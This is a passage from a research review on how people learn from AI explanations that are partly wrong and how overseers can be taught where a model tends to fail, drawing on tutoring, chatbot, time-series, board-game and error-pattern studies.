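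A general warning falls between these two cases, because the student knows that some answers are wrong but not which. *From Intuition to Understanding* (2025) tested this in a trial with 165 physics students. Some of them discussed common misconceptions about motion with an "AI Peer", after hearing that it could get up to 40 per cent of questions wrong. They scored 10.5 percentage points higher on a later test than a control group that had discussed the history of physics, but they may have gained just from spending time on the right topic. The trial suggests that people can learn from a partner they know is unreliable, but it can't show that the partner's mistakes helped.

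### Wrong explanations that still taught something

*Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments in which people practised high-school mathematics problems with different kinds of help, then took an unaided test on similar questions.

The first experiment had 1,200 participants and used correct explanations. Some participants saw only the correct answer to each practice problem, while others also saw an explanation by GPT-4. Some had to try the problem before seeing this help, and others saw it first. Explanations improved later scores, most of all for people who had tried the problem first. Kumar and colleagues found that people solved the test questions using strategies they had seen in the explanations.

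The second experiment added explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. People who saw them learned less on average than people who saw correct explanations, but more than people who saw only the correct answers. Because these results are averages, they are better evidence that the errors did limited damage than that a wrong explanation teaches more than a correct answer alone. Kumar and colleagues similarly conclude that certain types of error may be less harmful than people had thought.

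Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, varied how often the explanations were wrong. They randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups of about 63, and each learner worked through 12 mathematics problems on a tutoring platform. One group got no feedback. The other three got language-model feedback that was always right, wrong half the time, or always wrong. The errors were hallucinations that language models had produced. The study measured learning as the change in score on the same two questions, asked at the start and end of each lesson.

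Learners with entirely correct feedback and learners with entirely wrong feedback both improved significantly, and significantly more than learners without feedback. Learners with entirely wrong feedback spent more time on the problems than those without feedback and reported more confusion. The more errors the feedback contained, the less accurate learners thought it was.

Steinbach and colleagues suggest that people in the always-wrong group noticed the errors, so they spent longer on the feedback and thought harder about the problems. The feedback would then have worked like a deliberately wrong example, although its errors were not intended to teach. The extra time and the low accuracy ratings fit this account, but neither shows that noticing errors caused the learning. People might also have learned because getting any feedback made them look at a problem again.

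Learners whose feedback was wrong half the time did not improve significantly. Intermittent errors may be harder to deal with than constant ones, because a learner who has just read three correct explanations has little reason to doubt the fourth. But the result could also be due to chance. A significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in another don't show that the groups differ, and four groups of about 63 people are too small to detect a small difference reliably.

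The abstract contains two conflicting statements about how useful people found the feedback. The first is that the always-wrong group rated the feedback as more useful than the other two groups did, and the second is that perceived usefulness fell as errors increased. The second is more likely to be intended, because the abstract then contrasts these ratings with the learning gains and argues that tests are more informative than impressions. That argument makes sense only if people learned from feedback they thought was poor.

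### Planted errors in a statistics chatbot

A third experiment had a much worse outcome. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot for introductory statistics and put it on a website that resembled an ordinary online course. The participants, 177 college students and other adults, worked through practice problems and could ask the chatbot anything (Stevens News, *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?*, 2025). They could also use an online textbook and search engines.

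The team had programmed the chatbot to make a particular factual error about the topic each person was learning. A button under each reply let participants report a problem, and they earned a small bonus for doing so. Despite the bonus and the textbook, learners had on average only about a 15 per cent chance of reporting an error. They may have noticed slightly more errors than this, since some people may have doubted a reply without pressing the button.

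Learners who encountered errors got 25 to 30 per cent of the related practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66 per cent for learners whose chatbot made no errors. At the midpoints of these ranges, the errors cut the share of correct answers by more than half. Li and colleagues describe the design as quasi-experimental, which usually means that learners were not assigned to groups entirely at random. They adjusted for this statistically, and a gap of at least 30 percentage points would be hard to explain by pre-existing differences between the groups alone.

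Interviews and surveys showed why people missed the errors. Many checked a reply only if it conflicted with something they already believed. This works for someone who knows the subject, but a beginner has few beliefs that a false statement could contradict. Others assumed the chatbot knew better than they did, especially because it wrote fluently. People who trusted it less reported its errors more often.

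People with little experience of chatbots and non-native speakers of English were less likely to report the chatbot's errors. When the chatbot made errors, practice scores fell further among women and among people who started out knowing less statistics. Li suggests waiting to use such chatbots until students have learned the basics, for instance when they are revising for a test.

### Why the results differ

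The three experiments seem to disagree about whether wrong explanations do serious harm, but they did not ask the same thing.

| Experiment | What was wrong | Compared with | When scores were measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Arithmetic and final answers | Correct answers alone, and correct explanations | Afterwards, without help |
| Steinbach and colleagues | Half or all of the feedback | No feedback | Afterwards, on the same questions as before |
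| Li and colleagues | A planted factual error about the topic | A chatbot without errors | During practice |

The studies disagree partly because they used different comparison groups. Wrong explanations looked harmful compared with correct ones in the statistics experiment, and they produced smaller gains than correct ones in the experiments by Kumar and colleagues. They looked helpful compared with a bare answer or nothing. A school that can't afford any other feedback may care most about how wrong explanations compare with a bare answer or nothing. An overseer judging an AI system's work should care more about how they compare with correct explanations, because she can usually learn from a textbook or a colleague instead.

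Learners in the statistics experiment still had the chatbot during the practice problems. A learner who copies a false formula from it will fail the problem that depends on that formula, but she may not still believe the formula a week later. Li and colleagues report that undetected errors harmed learning and people's confidence in their own ability, though the large gap in scores comes from practice. Lasting harm is plausible, since medical students in an earlier experiment kept repeating an AI system's mistakes after they had stopped using it.

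The kind of error probably explains more. One of the tutors in the first experiment by Kumar and colleagues taught people to pick a convenient value for an unknown number. Suppose a price rises by 20 per cent and then falls by 20 per cent, and a student has to compare the final price with the original. She could start from a price of 100, which rises to 120 and then falls to 96, so the final price is 4 per cent lower. An explanation that ends at 98 because of a slip gives the wrong answer but still shows her a method she can use on the next problem, whereas an explanation that treats the two changes as cancelling out teaches her a false rule.

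This would explain why people could learn from explanations with arithmetic errors, since the first experiment showed that they took strategies from the explanations. It would also explain why a false fact about statistics did so much damage. But none of the three experiments randomly assigned people to see arithmetic slips or false concepts, and the experiments also differed in subject matter, learners and setting. The most useful next experiment would separate the types of error, as Steinbach and colleagues recommend.

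Seeing the correct answer may also protect people from wrong explanations. Everyone saw the correct answer in the first experiment by Kumar and colleagues. If learners also saw it when the explanations were wrong, they could tell that an explanation ending in a different number contained an error, and could look for it. The correct answer would not make it easy to detect a false reason that leads to that same answer. In the experiment on building styles, people who saw wrong reasons for correct labels could also learn from the labels. The statistics learners had to look up the correct information themselves, and most saw no need to.

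Some errors are also easier to notice than others. The learners whose feedback was always wrong had many chances to notice, and their ratings suggest that they did. The statistics chatbot made occasional false statements in fluent, mostly correct replies, and current tutors are much more like it. If a tutor is wrong in one message out of a hundred, a student may read correct explanations for weeks before the first error, and will trust the tutor more by then. A lower error rate therefore means that students are taught fewer false things, but they are probably also less likely to catch each one. None of these experiments tested an error rate as low as that of the best current tutors.

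The effect of prior knowledge varies between experiments. In the experiment by Steinbach and colleagues, people who knew more mathematics were better at recognising wrong feedback as inaccurate, but they did not learn significantly more or less from it than others. In the statistics experiment, people who knew less lost more. Bird experts were also better placed than beginners to use a mismatched photograph as a warning. The people who can best recognise a false lesson often need teaching least, because they already know the subject.

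These results give some support to the idea that people can learn from flawed explanations, but only if they can find the flaw or learn something sound despite it. A visible correct answer, a good method with a slip in it, or errors too frequent to miss could make this possible. Learners have none of these aids when an explanation teaches a false concept that is plausible and such errors are rare.

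### Warnings, doubt and shorter answers

If too much trust is part of the problem, a warning might help. Nagashima and colleagues tested one with 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 at a school in Tokyo. The pupils practised solving pairs of equations with a tutoring system in which a cartoon fox called Maddox gave hints. At three points, a message warned some pupils, chosen at random, that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about his guidance. The other pupils saw a message that only asked them to read what Maddox said carefully.

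Maddox never made a mistake, because the hints came from fixed rules that people had written, so any difference in behaviour came from the warning. Pupils who saw the warning asked for an average of 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for the others (p = .02). The two groups did not differ significantly in error rate or time spent on each step.

It is odd that pupils who were warned about unreliable hints asked the same fox for more of them. Some may have wanted a second hint to check the first, while others may have become less sure of themselves. The experiment can't show whether the warning would help pupils catch real errors, because the hints contained none. It can't show an effect on learning either, because cancelled classes kept many pupils from taking the final test.

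Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, tested two changes to a chatbot that made errors. One was to have it express uncertainty about every reply. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong statements, but the effects on what they learned were mixed. Constant uncertainty doesn't help learners tell which statements to check, and Li and colleagues conclude that such signals need to be more credible. They also point out that learners who stop using a chatbot need another way to stay engaged with the subject.

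The other version gave shorter replies. Learners became better at detecting faulty logic, perhaps because a gap in an argument is easier to see in a shorter one. They did not consult other sources more often, which fits the type of error they got better at detecting. A careful reader can find a contradiction within a reply, but has to look elsewhere to discover that a consistent statement is false.

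Marking the doubtful parts of a reply may work better than expressing doubt about all of it. In a talk about his group's research, Jake Hofman, who worked on the study by Kumar and colleagues, described an experiment in which people used a language model to research and choose between cars. When the model gave a wrong number, people mostly failed to notice and often chose the wrong car. Highlighting numbers according to the model's confidence greatly reduced this overreliance. The result concerns single decisions rather than learning, and highlighting would not flag errors that the model makes confidently.

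Developers can also try to prevent the errors. Liu and colleagues added instructions to ten of the teachers' chatbots, including instructions to base claims on available evidence and check their reasoning. In a study with 200 college students, the share of conversations with incorrect content fell from 10.3 to 2.1 per cent. But the share in which the chatbot gave away answers too early rose from 6.0 to 9.8 per cent. The study did not measure learning, so it can't show whether students were better off overall.

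Vetting is slower but more thorough. KQED, an American public broadcaster, describes an experiment in which researchers removed ChatGPT's wrong answers before adults saw its hints for mathematics problems. Those adults improved by 17 per cent on a short test afterwards, compared with less than 12 per cent for adults who saw hints by undergraduate tutors. This approach combines a language model's low-cost writing with the checking that made older tutoring systems reliable, but it works only for problems chosen in advance.

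### Letting learners correct their own mistakes

All these remedies assume that people learn from the explanation itself. Asher and colleagues found less support for this than they expected. They recruited 400 American adults who could not yet turn a description of a fence into an equation, and gave them three practice problems. In one, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard with sides x and y, and one side has a 10-foot gate that needs no fencing. The correct equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

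People were randomly assigned to one of four groups, which got different feedback after each attempt. The first group saw the correct equation. The second also saw a general explanation of it, with a diagram. The third saw all of this and, after a mistake, a few sentences by a language model about what they had done wrong. The fourth discussed the problem with a language model that responded with questions and didn't give the answer. One person in this group began with x + 2y = 500. The model's first question was what the perimeter would be without a gate, and its next was whether the gate took up a whole side or only part of it. The person then worked out the right equation.

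People in this fourth group corrected 131 of their 206 mistakes during the conversation. On later test questions like the practice problems, they scored 9 percentage points higher than the two groups that read explanations (p = .048), but they did no better on two questions that went beyond those problems. They also practised for 13.3 minutes, compared with about seven for the others. The others might have caught up if they had spent the extra time on more problems.

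Explaining the correct answer did not reliably improve learning over just showing it. On the practised skills, the first group did not differ significantly from the other three combined (p = .094), even though those three included the group that did best. Personal explanations taught no more than general ones. People nevertheless rated feedback with explanations as more effective, which is another sign that ratings are a poor guide to learning.

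This conflicts with the first experiment by Kumar and colleagues, in which explanations clearly helped. Asher and colleagues suggest that novices may be unable to use a detailed explanation, and they deliberately excluded anyone who could already solve this kind of problem. If they are right, a small error in an explanation may do little harm as long as the correct answer is also given, because beginners learn mostly from the answer. It would be risky to assume the same of false concepts, which a beginner might remember even if they would not have remembered a true explanation.

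A much larger trial also supports having pupils correct their own work. According to FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor*, more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Tennessee practised fractions in one of four ways. Pupils learned slightly more when an AI tutor took them through their mistakes and they then had to give three correct answers in a row on the same skill.

Guided correction can still lead to wrong explanations, because the tutor has to judge each of the student's steps, and Yasir and colleagues found that language models often approve wrong steps. In the fence experiment, the model had the correct equation and a ready-made explanation to work from. Yasir and colleagues propose that a system with a verified map of solutions decide whether each step is right, while a language model only conducts the conversation. Gupta and colleagues also see language models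 as a supplement to traditional tutors. Building the map would bring back much of the authoring work, and it requires someone who already knows the answers.

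## Time series and a board game: how correct an explanation must be to teach a rule

Steinbach and colleagues varied how many of a tutor's explanations were wrong, and the experiments on building styles and birds compared right explanations with wrong ones. But an explanation can also be slightly wrong, as when the coloured patch on an X-ray covers most of the cloudy area and a little healthy lung beside it. Developers often compare explanation methods by scoring how faithfully each reflects a model, and assume people will understand more with the higher-scoring ones. Gregor Baer and colleagues tested this assumption in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by making explanations wrong by exact amounts.

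Their 200 participants, who all had university degrees, learned to predict how a simulated AI would classify time series. These are sequences of measurements, drawn here as wavy lines. The team generated each line from 200 random steps up and down, then added a peak or a valley to a stretch of 30 points. The AI put every line with an added peak in class A and every line with an added valley in class B.

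The random steps produced other peaks and valleys of about the same size, so people could not easily see which one mattered. A highlight on the line showed where it was. The highlight did not reveal the answer, because added peaks and valleys were equally likely to appear anywhere. Participants had to work out that a highlighted peak meant A and a highlighted valley meant B.

An expert in the bird experiment could often name the species without the AI. Participants had no prior knowledge of these lines, which had no subject or axis labels, so they could predict well only by learning how the highlights related to the AI's decisions. Because the researchers simulated the AI, they also knew exactly which 30 points a faithful explanation should highlight, which they could not have known with a real model.

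One group saw highlights in the correct place. For the other three groups, the team shifted each highlight left or right at random, so that only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of it overlapped the correct region. In the 85 per cent group, every explanation was slightly wrong, rather than 15 in 100 being completely wrong.

Participants first predicted the class of 20 lines and learned after each one what the AI had decided. They then predicted 20 more without this feedback, as a test of forward simulation. Random guessing would get half right. Finally, they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

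| Overlap with the right region | Correct predictions in the test | People who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

### What the inconclusive result allows

People in the 70 per cent group scored 14.6 percentage points lower than those who saw fully correct highlights, and people in the 55 per cent group scored 16.5 points lower. Both differences are significant and amount to about three lines out of 20. Accuracy was much the same at 55 per cent overlap as at 70, and the team could rule out a further loss of ten points or more. But people at 70 per cent overlap were already close to guessing and had little accuracy left to lose, so this does not mean that people tolerated the worse highlights.

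The 85 per cent group scored 6.6 points lower than the group with correct highlights, a difference that was not significant. This does not show that explanations can be 15 per cent wrong without doing harm. The 95 per cent interval runs from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7, so the data fit a loss of three lines out of 20 about as well as they fit no loss. To show that people tolerate a flaw, researchers have to rule out a loss large enough to matter. Baer and colleagues had decided in advance that ten points would matter, and they could not rule out a loss of that size (p = .206).

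The researchers think the results point to a threshold between 100 and 70 per cent overlap, below which explanations stop helping. A steady decline fits the results about as well. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points between 100 and 85 per cent overlap and by 8.1 points between 85 and 70, then levelled off near the score for guessing. Only the second drop was statistically significant, largely because scores varied more among people with better highlights.

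### Finding the rule or missing it

Scores varied so much because some people found the rule and others did not. With fully correct highlights, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 lines, a score that someone guessing would reach less than one time in a hundred. Many of the others scored close to 50 per cent. The group's average of 69 per cent therefore describes neither set of people well. If the 23 averaged 90 per cent, for example, the other 28 must have averaged about 52. In the 70 and 55 per cent groups, nobody predicted more than 15 lines correctly.

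Misplaced highlights therefore seem to have reduced the number of people who found the rule, rather than making everyone slightly worse. An organisation that trains overseers would have to test each one individually, because an average of 69 per cent could mean that all of them can predict the system fairly well, or that nearly half understand it and the rest are guessing. Asking overseers whether they understand the system would not be enough, because 37 per cent of people in the 55 per cent group agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59 per cent of those who saw correct highlights.

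People who predicted well could not always describe the rule. Of the 23 who did well with correct highlights, 12 described the right pattern, nine described a wrong one and two described none. Some may have learned to recognise the shapes without being able to put them into words, much as people in the building experiment could label a style better than they could describe it.

Participants still had highlights during the test, and these were as inaccurate as the ones they had trained with, so someone who knew the rule could fail by applying it to the wrong peak. This may have happened in the 85 per cent group, where nine of the 17 people who described the right pattern predicted fewer than 16 lines correctly. It is less likely to explain the results at 70 and 55 per cent, because only six of the 98 people in those groups described the right pattern. To separate learning from help during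 the test, researchers could train people with misplaced highlights and then test everyone with correct ones.

The errors in the highlights did damage even though they were random and people learned the AI's true decision after every training line. People in the building experiment could learn from the whole photograph, but here people had almost no way except the highlight to find the part of the line that mattered, and the stretch next to that part could easily contain a misleading peak or valley.

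The 85 per cent figure is therefore unlikely to apply to other explanations. If a highlight on a photograph of a bird is slightly misplaced, people can still see which bird it is meant to mark. The experiment also had no group without highlights, so it cannot show whether misplaced highlights are worse than none. And because the simulated AI was always right, the experiment did not test faithful explanations of a model that relies on a false clue.

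### A correct strategy that made players worse

More than half of the participants could not predict the AI well even with a fully correct explanation. In a different line of research, some learners did worse with correct explanations than they would have with none. That research follows a standard called ultra-strong machine learning, which the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed in 1988. A system meets it if people who study what the system has learned perform better than people who learn from examples alone.

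In *Beneficial and harmful explanatory machine learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2021) applied this standard to noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). Their program, MIPlain, used inductive logic programming, a method for learning explicit logical rules from examples, to learn how the first player can win. The researchers then turned its rules into short texts and pictures.

The rules depend on pairs, where a pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. A player with two pairs wins on the next turn if the opponent has none, because the opponent can block only one of them. To win in three moves, the player first makes a single pair, which the opponent must block, and chooses its position so that the player's next move can create two pairs.

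Many adults already play noughts and crosses well, and early trials with the ordinary game showed no consistent effect, so the team disguised it as the Island Game. Players competed for nine territories on three islands, and won by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. These winning sets correspond to the rows, columns and diagonals of the original.

Participants first chose the best move in 15 positions. They could win five of these in one move, five in two and five in three. They then practised on nine positions, choosing between two moves in each and learning which was right. Half also saw MIPlain's explanation of why. Finally, everyone repeated the original 15 positions, rotated or flipped, without explanations. The main analysis covered 58 online participants, 29 in each group, who had middling scores at the start.

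| Moves needed to win | Strategy in the explanation | Effect on the final test |
|---|---|---|
| One | Complete a line | No benefit found |
| Two | Make two pairs and leave the opponent none | Better than practice alone (p = .028) |
| Three | Force a block, then make two pairs | Worse after the explanation (p = .005) |

The paper gives the sizes of these effects only in a chart. The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for benefit. The p-values appear uncorrected, and a simple correction for testing three kinds of position would raise them to .015 for harm and .084 for benefit. Both results come from small groups, and a separate sample of nine students was too small to confirm either.

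### How a true rule becomes a false one

Ai and colleagues think the three-move strategy did harm because people learned only part of it. An example in ordinary noughts and crosses shows how this could happen. Suppose X holds the top left corner, O holds the top middle square, and it is X's turn. If X makes a pair by taking the bottom left corner, O has to block in the middle of the left column. X then takes the centre, which makes two pairs, and wins.

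X could also make a pair by taking the bottom right corner. But O would then block in the centre, which gives O a pair in the middle column. X has to block that, and can no longer force a win. Someone who remembers the whole strategy will reject this move because it does not lead to two pairs. But if they remember only "make a pair and force a block", they have learned a wrong rule from a correct explanation, and have no reason to prefer one corner to the other.

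Written answers from 30 other online participants and a group of students fit this account. When asked to describe their strategy in three-move positions, nobody met the researchers' standard for a high-quality description, and very few mentioned more than two of its conditions. People who mentioned more conditions tended to choose better moves. However, the experiment did not directly test whether half-remembered rules caused the wrong moves. Some people may have found the long explanations tiring or confusing.

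The team had designed the experiment to test a theory they call the "cognitive window", which is based on research in cognitive science. Under this theory, an explanation helps only if it is simple enough to learn and makes the task easier than working it out without the explanation. They predict that an explanation will do harm if it is too complex and bring no benefit if it saves no work.

To measure complexity, they count how many different rules of the same length a learner might have to consider:

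number of possible rules = (m × p¹⁺ʲ)ⁿ

In this formula, n is the number of clauses, or separate statements, in the rule. Each clause follows one of m templates and can have up to j conditions, and p is the number of basic concepts, such as counting pairs. With the values the team used for the Island Game (m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2), each clause has 32 possible forms. There are therefore 1,024 possible rules with two clauses, about a million with four, and about 34 billion with seven, the number in the three-move strategy.

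The researchers put the limit at two clauses for the online participants and four for the students. They estimated these limits from written answers about the same game, so the experiment could not test limits fixed in advance. The formula also assumes that people learn by searching through possible rules, which seems a better description of learning from examples than of reading an explanation. It is probably safer to treat the formula as a rough measure of length.

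For the second condition, they add up the symbols in each step of a rule to estimate how much a person has to keep in mind while applying it. A noughts-and-crosses board counts as ten symbols, one for each of its nine squares and one for the board itself. Imagining a single move counts as 34 in one of their examples, because the player has to keep in mind the positions before and after it. The one-move strategy saves no work, since anyone looking for a win already looks for a line to complete. The two-move strategy saves work because a player can count pairs instead of imagining every possible reply. By this measure the three-move strategy saves work too, so its problem was its length.

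The second condition resembles the finding that people check an AI's suggestion when the explanation makes checking much easier than solving the maze themselves. Teaching also requires the first condition, because a learner has to remember the rule once the explanation is gone. A highlighted route through the maze could be hundreds of squares long and still be useful, because people only had to follow it.

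### Later tests of the two conditions

Two later experiments by members of the same group give the theory only weak support. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) taught people to sort fruit by weight using a balance scale. Some people first learned the simpler task of merging two sets of fruit already in order, while others learned sorting first. Half of the people in each condition also saw correct explanations of merging, based on rules that a program had learned.

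Among the 79 people in the analysis, those who learned merging first were later better at sorting (p = .001), which fits the idea that people learn a complex strategy more easily in small steps. The explanations had no significant effect on either task. The team had predicted that explanations would not help with merging, because the rule saved no work, and took the result as confirmation. This is the same mistake as concluding that 15 per cent error is harmless. With about 40 people on each side of the comparison, the study could have missed a real benefit.

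*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write the explanations. Participants had to choose the most informative test for finding a fault in an electrical circuit. If any of eight parts could be faulty, the best test narrows the fault to four parts whatever the result. This yields one bit of information, while a test that separates one part from the other seven yields only 0.54 bits on average. Participants practised on circuits, then solved test problems about circuits, water pipes and searching an ordered list, which all reward the same strategy.

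The researchers checked the language models' explanations for technical errors before using them, but the 62 people who saw them did not do significantly better on any of the three tasks than the 40 who learned without explanations. Another 42 people saw short explanations by experts and did no better overall either. But among participants who did well on their first question, those with the experts' explanations scored higher on circuits than those with the language models' explanations (p = .038) or none (p = .046). This analysis was exploratory and divided people by a single question, so the result needs repeating.

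Three language models had also rated the explanations, and scored the pipeline's longer texts higher than the templates that researchers had written for the Island Game and the sorting experiment. For one of the circuit tasks, they gave high scores to several explanations that the researchers then rejected for ignoring how the circuit was connected. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may be better judges. But catching every error would not solve the general problem, because the checked explanations were correct and still produced no measurable benefit.

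### Correct text and correct lessons

Correctness matters most when learners have nothing else to learn from, as with the highlighted lines. Even then, people given correct explanations can miss the rule completely, or learn part of it and apply that part where it fails. Anyone checking an overseer's lessons therefore needs to test what the overseer has learned as well as whether the lessons are true.

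Making an explanation easier to learn may make it less complete. The three-move strategy could be shortened to "make a pair where the block doesn't give your opponent a pair". This separates the good corner from the bad one in the example, and most people could remember it, but it is flawed because it leaves out the two pairs that win the game. None of these experiments compared a full rule with a deliberately shortened one. If the short version taught people better, that would be evidence that this kind of flaw can help instruction, although someone who knew the whole rule would still have to decide what was safe to leave out.

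## Lessons about where a model fails

In the experiment with time series, people tried to learn the whole rule that a model followed, and most did not find it. An overseer may not need to know the whole rule. A failure pattern describes a kind of input on which a model is often wrong, such as long divisions or photographs taken at night. Someone who knows a few of these patterns can carefully check the model's outputs on those inputs and spend less time on the rest, even without knowing why the model fails on them.

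Lessons about where a model fails are meant to help overseers choose which outputs to check. In grading workshops run by Faas and colleagues, most participants began by regrading every answer. One blamed the layout, which looked like an ordinary exam and brought back old habits. Another found it hard to concentrate on overseeing a system they knew so little about. When participants decided to check only some answers, they had to guess which ones mattered. They chose answers with full marks or none, and unusual answers, because they expected the AI to do worse on these.

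Suppose the AI marked 10 of the 82 answers wrongly, and six of those mistakes are among the 15 answers that solve the exercise in an unusual way. An overseer who has time to check 20 answers properly, and picks them at random, will find two or three mistakes on average. If she knows that the AI often marks unusual solutions wrongly, she can check those 15 answers and five others, and will find at least six mistakes.

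Researchers have tried to produce such lessons automatically, in four stages. They first run the model on questions with known answers and mark which ones it gets wrong. Software then looks for groups of similar questions that the model often gets wrong, and describes each group in words. The researchers turn each description into a guideline, such as "do not use the model for linear equations in one variable", and people practise applying it. Finally, the researchers test whether the practice helped. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues set out these stages to find out why an earlier attempt had worked for images but not for a language model (*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, 2025).

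### Traffic lights and exam questions

That attempt grew out of a study in which people had to work out the lessons themselves. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) gave people chosen examples of a model's successes and failures. Only half of the participants accurately described where the model was strong and weak, and that half performed better than the rest. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) therefore had software write the descriptions.

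The IntegrAI method starts with records of how people do a task alone and when they choose to use the AI's answer. It converts each case into a list of numbers, so that similar cases have similar lists, and searches for clusters of cases in which people rely on the AI too much or too little. A language model then describes each cluster. In one example, the cluster contained pictures of empty highways at night, but the model's first description omitted that there were no cars. The program then found a picture outside the cluster that resembled this description, a busy city street at night, and the language model used this counterexample to write a better description.

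In each lesson, people judged one example case while seeing the AI's answer, then learned whether they and the AI had been right. Next they read a description of the whole cluster, the accuracy of people and of the AI on it, and advice on whether to use or ignore the AI's answer. They could also browse other cases from the cluster. The program repeated any lesson whose example they had got wrong.

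The researchers tested the lessons on two tasks. In one, people said whether a blurred picture of a road contained a traffic light. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. For each question, they saw an answer and a one-sentence explanation by GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. The recommendations in the table are reminders, shown during the test, to use or ignore the AI.

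| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI and recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Person with AI and recommendations, after lessons | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lessons raised accuracy on the pictures by 5.4 percentage points (p = .042 after correction for multiple comparisons), with about 50 people in each condition. They made no difference on the exam questions.

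It is unclear what people learned from the lessons about pictures. One of the ten descriptions mentions city streets and highways with varying weather, traffic and signs, which fits almost anything a driver sees. Another group practised on examples chosen by a different method, with feedback but no descriptions, and scored 80.4 per cent. Judging from the standard errors, the 2.2-point gap between this group and the one with full lessons could easily be due to chance. Practice with feedback may therefore have helped about as much as the descriptions did.

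Everyone in the picture study, including people who got no lessons, had also read a card about how accurate the AI was. Its accuracy was 90 per cent for pictures with more than five traffic lights, 86 per cent for pictures with none and 62 per cent for pictures with one to four. This information is specific and true but hard to use, because a person has to know how many traffic lights are in a picture before they can tell whether to trust the AI to say if there are any.

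Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons why the lessons did not help with the exam questions. GPT-3.5 was much more accurate than the participants, so they had little to gain by ignoring it. Its explanations also often included a statement that the question lacked the information needed to answer it, so participants already had a warning. When the explanation for a single answer includes such a warning, a general lesson may add little.

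### Which patterns are worth teaching

Stringham and colleagues looked for other reasons. If a model's errors are scattered over hundreds of unrelated kinds of question, no short list of lessons can cover them. To test whether a pattern is worth teaching, they use two measures:

coverage = the model's errors within the pattern ÷ all the model's errors

error ratio = wrong cases within the pattern ÷ right cases within the pattern

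Suppose an AI has marked 1,000 student answers, 100 of them wrongly. The table compares a narrow pattern with a broad one.

| Pattern | Answers | Marked wrongly | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right result by an unusual method | 40 | 30 | 30 ÷ 100 = 30% | 30 ÷ 10 = 3 |
| Longer than two sentences | 600 | 80 | 80 ÷ 100 = 80% | 80 ÷ 520 = 0.15 |

An overseer who learns the narrow pattern can correct 30 mistakes by rechecking 40 answers. With the broad pattern, she can find 80 mistakes, but she has to recheck 600 answers, so she does not do much better than if she picked answers at random. A high error ratio alone doesn't make a pattern useful either. A pattern that fits just one answer, which the AI got wrong, has the highest possible error ratio but covers only 1 per cent of the mistakes.

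Stringham and colleagues treated a pattern as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model is wrong in at least one of every three cases. They think the right cutoff depends on context. In medical diagnosis, a ratio of 0.33, or one error in four cases, might justify a warning.

Any such cutoff makes the guideline wrong for some cases by design. At a ratio of 0.5, the model is right on two-thirds of the cases for which people learn not to use it. Rechecking those cases only takes overseers extra time, but discarding the outputs loses two correct ones for every wrong one.

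To find out whether such patterns exist, the researchers used questions that people had already sorted by topic: the mathematics and health questions from MMLU, which are labelled by subject, and MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems labelled by the skill each one requires. They then tested whether automatic methods could rediscover the topics that passed the cutoff. One method gave GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, all the questions a model had got wrong and asked what they had in common. Another was IntegrAI. A third model rated how well the resulting descriptions matched each known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect).

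| Questions and model | Patterns above the cutoff | Share of errors covered | Match: simple prompt | Match: IntegrAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU mathematics, GPT-3.5 | 5 | 100% | 4.47 | 2.40 |
| MMLU health, GPT-3.5 | 2 | 36.7% | 3.50 | 2.67 |
| MathCAMPS, GPT-3.5 | 5 | 37.6% | 3.67 | 3.13 |
| MathCAMPS, GPT-4o | 1 | 11.2% | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Patterns worth teaching did exist. In MMLU mathematics, every subject passed the cutoff, so the five lessons amount to advice not to use GPT-3.5 for mathematics. GPT-4o had only one such pattern on the school problems, and an overseer who learned it would still not know where to look for the other 89 per cent of the model's errors. Some of those errors may follow patterns that the skill labels do not capture, but there are probably also fewer easy lessons to teach about a better model.

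The automatic descriptions were less reliable than the patterns themselves. Descriptions that scored 4 generally had enough detail to be useful, while those that scored 3 often left out something important and could mislead. One known weakness was multiplying and dividing fractions, but one description, which scored 2, referred to complicated fraction arithmetic, "especially addition and subtraction". An overseer who learned this would check the model's addition and subtraction closely and might trust its multiplication and division, where the errors were.

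These scores also do not penalise a method for inventing additional patterns, because they only measure how well it recovers the ones the researchers already knew about. Stringham and colleagues acknowledge they have no automatic way to compare the full sets of patterns different methods produce. An overseer who has to act on every lesson would need to know how many are false.

### Anticipating errors without being able to fix them

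Stringham and colleagues also questioned how the earlier study measured success. A person may know that the model is probably wrong about a question but still be unable to answer it themselves. Their accuracy with the AI then stays the same, even though they have learned what the lesson was meant to teach.

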